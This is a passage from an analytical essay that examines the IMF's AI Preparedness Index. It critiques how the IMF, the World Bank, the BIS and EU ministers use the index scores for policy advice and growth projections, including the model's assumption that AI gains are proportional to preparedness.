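Economic complexity is also an odd benchmark for countries that live off natural resources. Kazakhstan has the largest margin in the sample, and Mandon notes that it mostly exports hydrocarbons and minerals, which gives it a low complexity value. But oil revenue can still pay for broadband and schools. Australia and Norway probably have larger margins for the same reason, since they are much richer than the complexity of their exports would suggest. Comparing scores with income per person would likely produce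 a different list.

### What the overperformers did

Mandon describes policies in ten of the 24 countries. Singapore published a national AI strategy in 2019 and built a toolkit for firms to test their AI systems. Denmark adopted ethical principles for AI, and Finland and Norway also emphasized ethics in their AI or digital strategies. China built the world's largest 5G network. Malaysia's 2021 AI roadmap included retraining, and Kazakhstan plans to teach AI skills to a million people. India's FutureSkills program has reached over 1.8 million learners. Ghana and Rwanda each planned a Responsible AI Office.

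These policies probably don't explain the scores. The scores are for 2023, while Kazakhstan's plan covers 2024 to 2029 and Norway's strategy covers 2024 to 2030. The index also doesn't measure AI ethics rules. Mandon doesn't check whether countries that scored lower than predicted, such as Brazil, Mexico and Turkey, had similar strategies.

His explanation for Rwanda is more convincing. He credits its tax collection, its work with donors and a centralized government that can push through reforms. These are general strengths of the state, and the index measures government effectiveness. He also suggests that Confucian values or higher average cognitive ability might explain why East Asian countries do well. The model averaging gave the Confucian variable a probability of only 40 percent, and he didn't test cognitive ability.

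In Mandon's figures, regulation makes up the largest share of the score among the high-income overperformers (27.9 percent) and the poorest group (30.1 percent), although for upper-middle-income countries digital infrastructure comes first, with 28.8 percent against 24.5 percent for regulation. His World Bank blog post about the study nevertheless calls regulation and ethics the top driver of overperformance in every income group and advises governments to start with governance instead of infrastructure.

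These shares are also population-weighted averages, so India dominates the poorest group. India's published pillar contributions imply shares of about 22 percent for infrastructure, 24 percent for human capital, 22 percent for innovation and 31 percent for regulation. The group's shares are 22, 25, 23 and 30 percent. The pattern attributed to the seven countries is therefore close to India's own, and it is weak evidence for what Ghana or Tunisia should do first.

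### Scores and actual use of AI

The available figures suggest that people and firms in countries with higher AIPI scores use AI more, as expected if the index measures readiness to adopt it. According to the World Bank, about 23 percent of formal firms in India report using some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, and the gap is wider for advanced uses. It also reports that in Latin America and the Caribbean, the median share of working-age adults who use generative AI is 17 percent, about half the rate in the United States and Canada. The average AIPI score is 0.43 for Latin America and the Caribbean and 0.74 for North America.

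But both comparisons are between a richer place and a poorer one, so national income would have predicted the same result. They also count anyone who reports using AI. The World Bank finds that Latin American firms have adopted AI widely but rarely build it into their core business, where it would raise productivity.

Other research suggests that good English and specialization in services that can be sold online affect AI use, but the AIPI has no indicator for either. Mandon cites a 2024 World Bank paper by Liu and Wang, who found higher use of generative AI in countries with good English and in those that specialize in such services. They also found that middle-income countries use generative AI more than expected from the size of their economies, while low-income countries are underrepresented among users.

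A better test would compare countries with similar incomes and different scores. Rwanda and Mozambique are both low-income, but Rwanda scores 0.437 and Mozambique 0.257. If the index captures something beyond wealth, AI use should be clearly higher in Rwanda. The age of the data would be an advantage in this test, because the scores mostly predate the spread of generative AI and so count as a prediction.

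## How the IMF and others use the index

### Which reforms should come first

IMF staff use the AIPI mainly to advise governments on what to fix first. Cazzaniga and colleagues recommend that low-income countries and less prepared emerging markets start with digital infrastructure and skills, and that advanced economies and better prepared emerging markets work on innovation and adapt their laws. In the poorer countries that already have decent foundations, better regulation could attract private investment in digital business. Many low-income governments have little to spend, so the economists suggest they concentrate on projects with high returns.

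The evidence cited for this advice is the correlation between each pillar and the size of a country's digital sector. These correlations are consistent with the advice, but they don't show what a government should do first.

The strength of a correlation depends on how much countries differ. If nearly all low-income countries have weak regulation, regulation will poorly predict which of them have larger digital sectors, even if better regulation would help them all. The samples are also small. Only 35 of the 142 countries are advanced economies, so a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7. A modestly stronger correlation for regulation than for innovation could easily be due to chance.

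The correlations also don't test the main claim, which is that better regulation achieves less where networks and skills are poor. That would require comparing the results of similar regulatory reforms in countries with good and bad infrastructure, which one year of scores doesn't allow. The correlations don't account for cost either. Laying fiber across a large, poor country costs far more than rewriting an e-commerce law, so the law might sensibly come first even if it achieves less.

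The advice is still reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the index, since a firm with no internet connection can't use AI that runs in a distant data center. Mandon's World Bank blog post used the same scores to recommend the reverse order, with governance before infrastructure.

### Advice to South Korea

The IMF's regular review of a member's economy, the Article IV consultation, often comes with background studies called selected issues papers. For South Korea's review, *Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the country's pillar scores with the median for advanced economies. Four of its six authors work at Korea's central bank.

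*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI and growth, lists Korea's overall score as 0.73. Chang and colleagues find that Korea scores above the median overall and ranks third in the world on innovation and economic integration. People Matters, a trade publication, reports that Korea ranks 15th of 165 on the whole index.

Korea falls below the median on only one pillar, human capital and labor market policies. Chang and colleagues recommend more flexible labor markets, retraining, and unemployment insurance that covers more non-regular and self-employed workers.

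Korea's contribution from this pillar is 0.16, only slightly below the median of 0.17 for the 36 advanced economies in the list. The pillar also relies heavily on a survey of executives, who may have their own reasons to want flexible labor markets. Data on workers support the recommendation better. People Matters reports that Koreans tend to stay in similar fields when they change jobs, and that only 31 percent moved to roles with more protection from automation between 2009 and 2022.

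Chang and colleagues also looked at individual indicators, which is probably the best way to use the index. Korea scores poorly on the cost of internet access relative to income, but they point out that this indicator doesn't fully reflect how much data people use. The price per gigabyte might be a better measure, though few countries have comparable figures.

Their data on firms show differences within Korea that a national score can hide. Only 4.3 percent of Korean firms used AI in 2022, up from 1.4 percent in 2017, but the rate in information and communications was about 18 percent. They found significant gains from AI only in large and mature firms. The AIPI has no indicator for the gap between large and small firms, which may matter more in Korea than a difference of a hundredth of a point in the labor policy score.

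### Europe and sub-Saharan Africa

*The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a background note for a September meeting of EU finance ministers in Dublin, charts scores on the index's four pillars across Europe. The chart wrongly labels the scores as percentages of GDP. In the country list, EU members range from 0.56 for Hungary to 0.78 for Denmark. The note recommends reforms to improve preparedness in general. It also recommends completing the EU's single market, partly because young firms need better access to risk capital.

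The note uses a different measure, the Skill Readiness Index, to discuss skills. This index combines the supply of graduates who have new skills, adults' literacy, numeracy and problem-solving, and participation in job-related training. It reflects workers' abilities more closely than a survey of executives does, and its use suggests that the AIPI is too coarse for detailed advice on training.

*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an IMF paper, uses the index to compare sub-Saharan Africa with other regions. Sub-Saharan Africa scores lowest, which the paper attributes to gaps in digital infrastructure, skills and regulatory capacity. It identifies Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda, the Seychelles and South Africa as better prepared, though still far behind Singapore.

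Their recommendations broadly put foundations first, but they start with electricity, which the index leaves out. They estimate that AI could raise the region's productivity over a decade by between 0.2 percent, under current conditions, and 2.1 percent, if AI spreads quickly and widely.

The paper also contains figures on AI use, based on activity on Windows devices, that don't fully match the index. India scores 0.49 on the index, Bangladesh 0.38 and Pakistan 0.37, all above Nigeria at 0.34 and Ethiopia at 0.25. But AI use is about 8 percent in South Asia, compared with about 9 percent in sub-Saharan Africa.

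People disagree about whether low scores rule out "leapfrogging", where a poor country skips an older technology and adopts a newer one. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026) calls leapfrogging into AI readiness a "comfortable fiction", citing average scores of 0.68 for advanced economies and 0.32 for low-income countries. Schindler and colleagues are more hopeful, reporting that AI farming advice, some of it sent by text message, has already raised yields and incomes by 10 percent or more.

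A low score is weak evidence against this sort of progress. Cerutti and colleagues give the example of M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment system, which spread among people who had no bank branch nearby. Just before that, Kenya would have scored badly on an index of readiness for digital banking that counted bank branches. Vota's argument is stronger for uses that need reliable connections and trained staff, such as running AI systems in hospitals.

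### How the index enters the IMF's growth model

In the most ambitious use of the AIPI, an April 2025 IMF working paper by Cerutti and colleagues estimated how much AI would raise output in different parts of the world over ten years.

They start with total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amount of labor and capital doesn't explain. Simulations of the British economy give them a benchmark gain from AI, which they rescale for each region:

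TFP gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) / (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access

Preparedness is the region's average AIPI score, and exposure is its share of highly exposed jobs. Access stands for the availability of chips, data and other AI technology, and equals 1 if nothing restricts it.

The model's low-income group scores 0.35 and the United States 0.77. Before exposure counts, low-income countries therefore get 0.35 / 0.77, or 45 percent, of the American gain. Cerutti and colleagues then divide each economy into three sectors and give more exposed sectors larger gains. The last column below multiplies the 45 percent by the ratio of the two exposures:

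| Sector | Exposure, low-income countries | Exposure, United States | Low-income gain (% of US gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradable, such as farming and most manufacturing | 0.17 | 0.43 | 18 |
| Non-tradable, such as construction, health and education | 0.47 | 0.67 | 32 |
| AI-intensive, such as finance and computing | 0.72 | 0.85 | 39 |

With sectors weighted by their share of each economy, the overall productivity gain in low-income countries is roughly 27 percent of the US gain. Preparedness accounts for more of that shortfall than exposure does.

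The economists feed these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy, in which firms invest more as productivity rises and countries affect one another through trade. They run a high case, where American productivity rises by 4.3 percent over ten years, and a low case, where it rises by 1.5 percent. These are the resulting increases in output after ten years, compared with a world without the AI gains:

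| Region | Preparedness | High case (%) | Low case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Emerging markets in Asia, plus Russia and others | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
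| Rest of the world | 0.35 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly higher American figures, 5.6 and 1.9 percent. World output rises by nearly 4 percent in the high case and 1.3 percent in the low case.

Low-income countries gain half as much output as the United States, although their productivity gain is only about a quarter as large. Trade and investment probably explain the difference. China gains less than its preparedness suggests because so many of its people work in manufacturing, where fewer jobs are exposed to AI. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate China's gain, since AI could also improve robots and machines.

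The paper's abstract says that growth effects in advanced economies could be "more than double" those in low-income countries. In the table, the American gain is exactly double the gain in low-income countries, and the European gain is 1.6 times as large. The claim fits these figures better if low-income countries include the "rest of the world", which the paper describes as mainly low-income.

That region is a rough approximation. The model's low-income group has only eight countries, including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Senegal, and the model applies their preparedness and exposure to the rest of the world. It therefore uses a score of 0.35 for Ethiopia, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates, whose own scores are 0.25, 0.23 and 0.63.

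### Restricted access and better preparedness

Cerutti and colleagues also tested two changes to the high case. In the first, export restrictions or other barriers cut access from 1 to 0.5 in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China. This halves their productivity gains and lowers their output gains by about one percentage point on average. The effect on American growth becomes more than three times the effect in low-income countries. Emerging markets lose more than low-income countries because they had more to gain from AI.

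In the second, poorer countries raise their preparedness to that of the best country in their peer group:

- Emerging markets in Asia and nearby countries go from 0.50 to 0.63, Malaysia's score.
- Other emerging markets go from 0.50 to 0.59, Chile's score.
- Low-income countries and the rest of the world go to 0.48.

The output gap narrows but remains large, and world output rises only slightly, as the formula would suggest. With an index score of 0.48, low-income countries would still get only 62 percent of the American productivity gain, before accounting for differences in job exposure to AI. Even with the American score of 0.77, they would gain less than the United States because fewer of their jobs are exposed.

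The starting point for low-income countries is unclear. It is 0.35 in the main table of inputs but 0.38 in a footnote on this scenario. Reaching 0.48 raises their productivity gain by 37 percent if they start at 0.35 and by 26 percent if they start at 0.38. The target is also ambitious, since it matches the score of Vietnam, an emerging market in the model, while the highest score among the model's eight low-income countries is Senegal's 0.40.

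### The effect of preparedness is an assumption

Cerutti and colleagues assumed, rather than estimated, that the productivity gains from AI are proportional to a country's AIPI score, so a country with twice the score gets twice the gain, other things being equal. They did not base this assumption on data on AI use or productivity.

It is a strong assumption, because the index has no true zero. If the IMF had set the zero point lower, so that every score was 0.2 higher, low-income countries would get 57 percent of the American gain before accounting for exposure, instead of 45 percent, even though nothing in any country had changed.

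In its abstract, the paper claims to "show that AI will exacerbate cross-country income inequality". More precisely, AI does so in the paper's model if poorly prepared countries gain proportionally less. That may well be true, and the paper calls its results scenarios rather than definitive forecasts. But the model isn't evidence that preparedness matters, because it assumes that preparedness matters.

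Others who use the results often omit this caveat. The note for EU finance ministers says Cerutti and colleagues "find" unequal gains, and cites these gains in warning of a higher risk of conflict between countries. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) expect advanced economies to capture more of the gains because of their preparedness and access. Their IMF note draws on a December 2025 workshop whose participants also named energy supply, slow-moving organizations and lack of trust as obstacles, none of which the AIPI measures directly.

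The size of the benchmark is also uncertain, though it barely affects the ratios between regions. Aldasoro and colleagues collected six estimates of AI's effect on productivity in rich economies, with a median of 0.48 percentage points a year. Cerutti and colleagues' "high" case for the United States is about 0.42 points a year, close to the middle of those estimates.

### Uses outside the IMF

Other institutions mostly use the AIPI as background. Export Finance Australia, Australia's export credit agency, notes that emerging and lower-income countries bought 57 percent of Australian exports in 2023 and look less prepared for AI than North America and Europe. That comparison matches the scores, though AI preparedness is a poor guide to demand for Australian iron ore.

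The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a forum owned by central banks, went further with the index in a 2026 bulletin on AI and central banks. In an annex, Aldasoro and colleagues compare the 2023 scores with what happened to economies afterward. This improves on the IMF model because the data could have shown that preparedness made no difference.

They find that labor productivity grew faster between late 2023 and late 2025 in better prepared countries, and suggest that some effects of AI may already be visible. But the comparison covers only 19 economies, all rich. In a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to pass the usual test for statistical significance, and the annex doesn't give the correlation. The United States could also have pulled ahead for reasons unrelated to AI.

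The annex links higher scores to two other changes over the same period. Across 21 economies, the terms of trade (the price of exports relative to imports) worsened more in those with better digital infrastructure. Aldasoro and colleagues think this is because these economies imported so much equipment for digital investment. Across 24 economies, consumption tended to fall as a share of GDP where preparedness was higher, which would fit an investment boom.

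The explanation is plausible, but Norway's and Australia's terms of trade depend heavily on gas and mineral prices, and two such countries can change the slope of a line fitted to 21 points. The annex also describes these results as effects of "AI exposure", although the charts use preparedness scores.

Aldasoro and colleagues compare the Beveridge curve, the relationship between job vacancies and unemployment, in seven countries with high AIPI scores and seven with low ones. They find a steeper curve in the high-scoring group and associate low preparedness with a labor market that is worse at matching workers to jobs. They define a high score as one above the global median, but all 14 countries are well above it. India was in the top half with 0.49, and the lowest scorer in the "low" group, Italy, has 0.62. That group also includes Austria (0.72), Canada (0.71) and France (0.70). Austria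 is only about 0.01 below Australia and the United Kingdom, which are in the "high" group. The difference between the curves may be real, but it is hard to attribute to AI preparedness.

The annex also estimates the short-term effect of AI on growth, using a method from an earlier BIS working paper. It expresses each result relative to Cambodia, which has the lowest score in the sample, so the figures don't give the total effect of AI in any country. On average, AI adds 0.42 percentage points more to growth in advanced economies than in Cambodia, and 0.24 points more in emerging markets. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the larger effect in advanced economies mostly to the mix of industries there.
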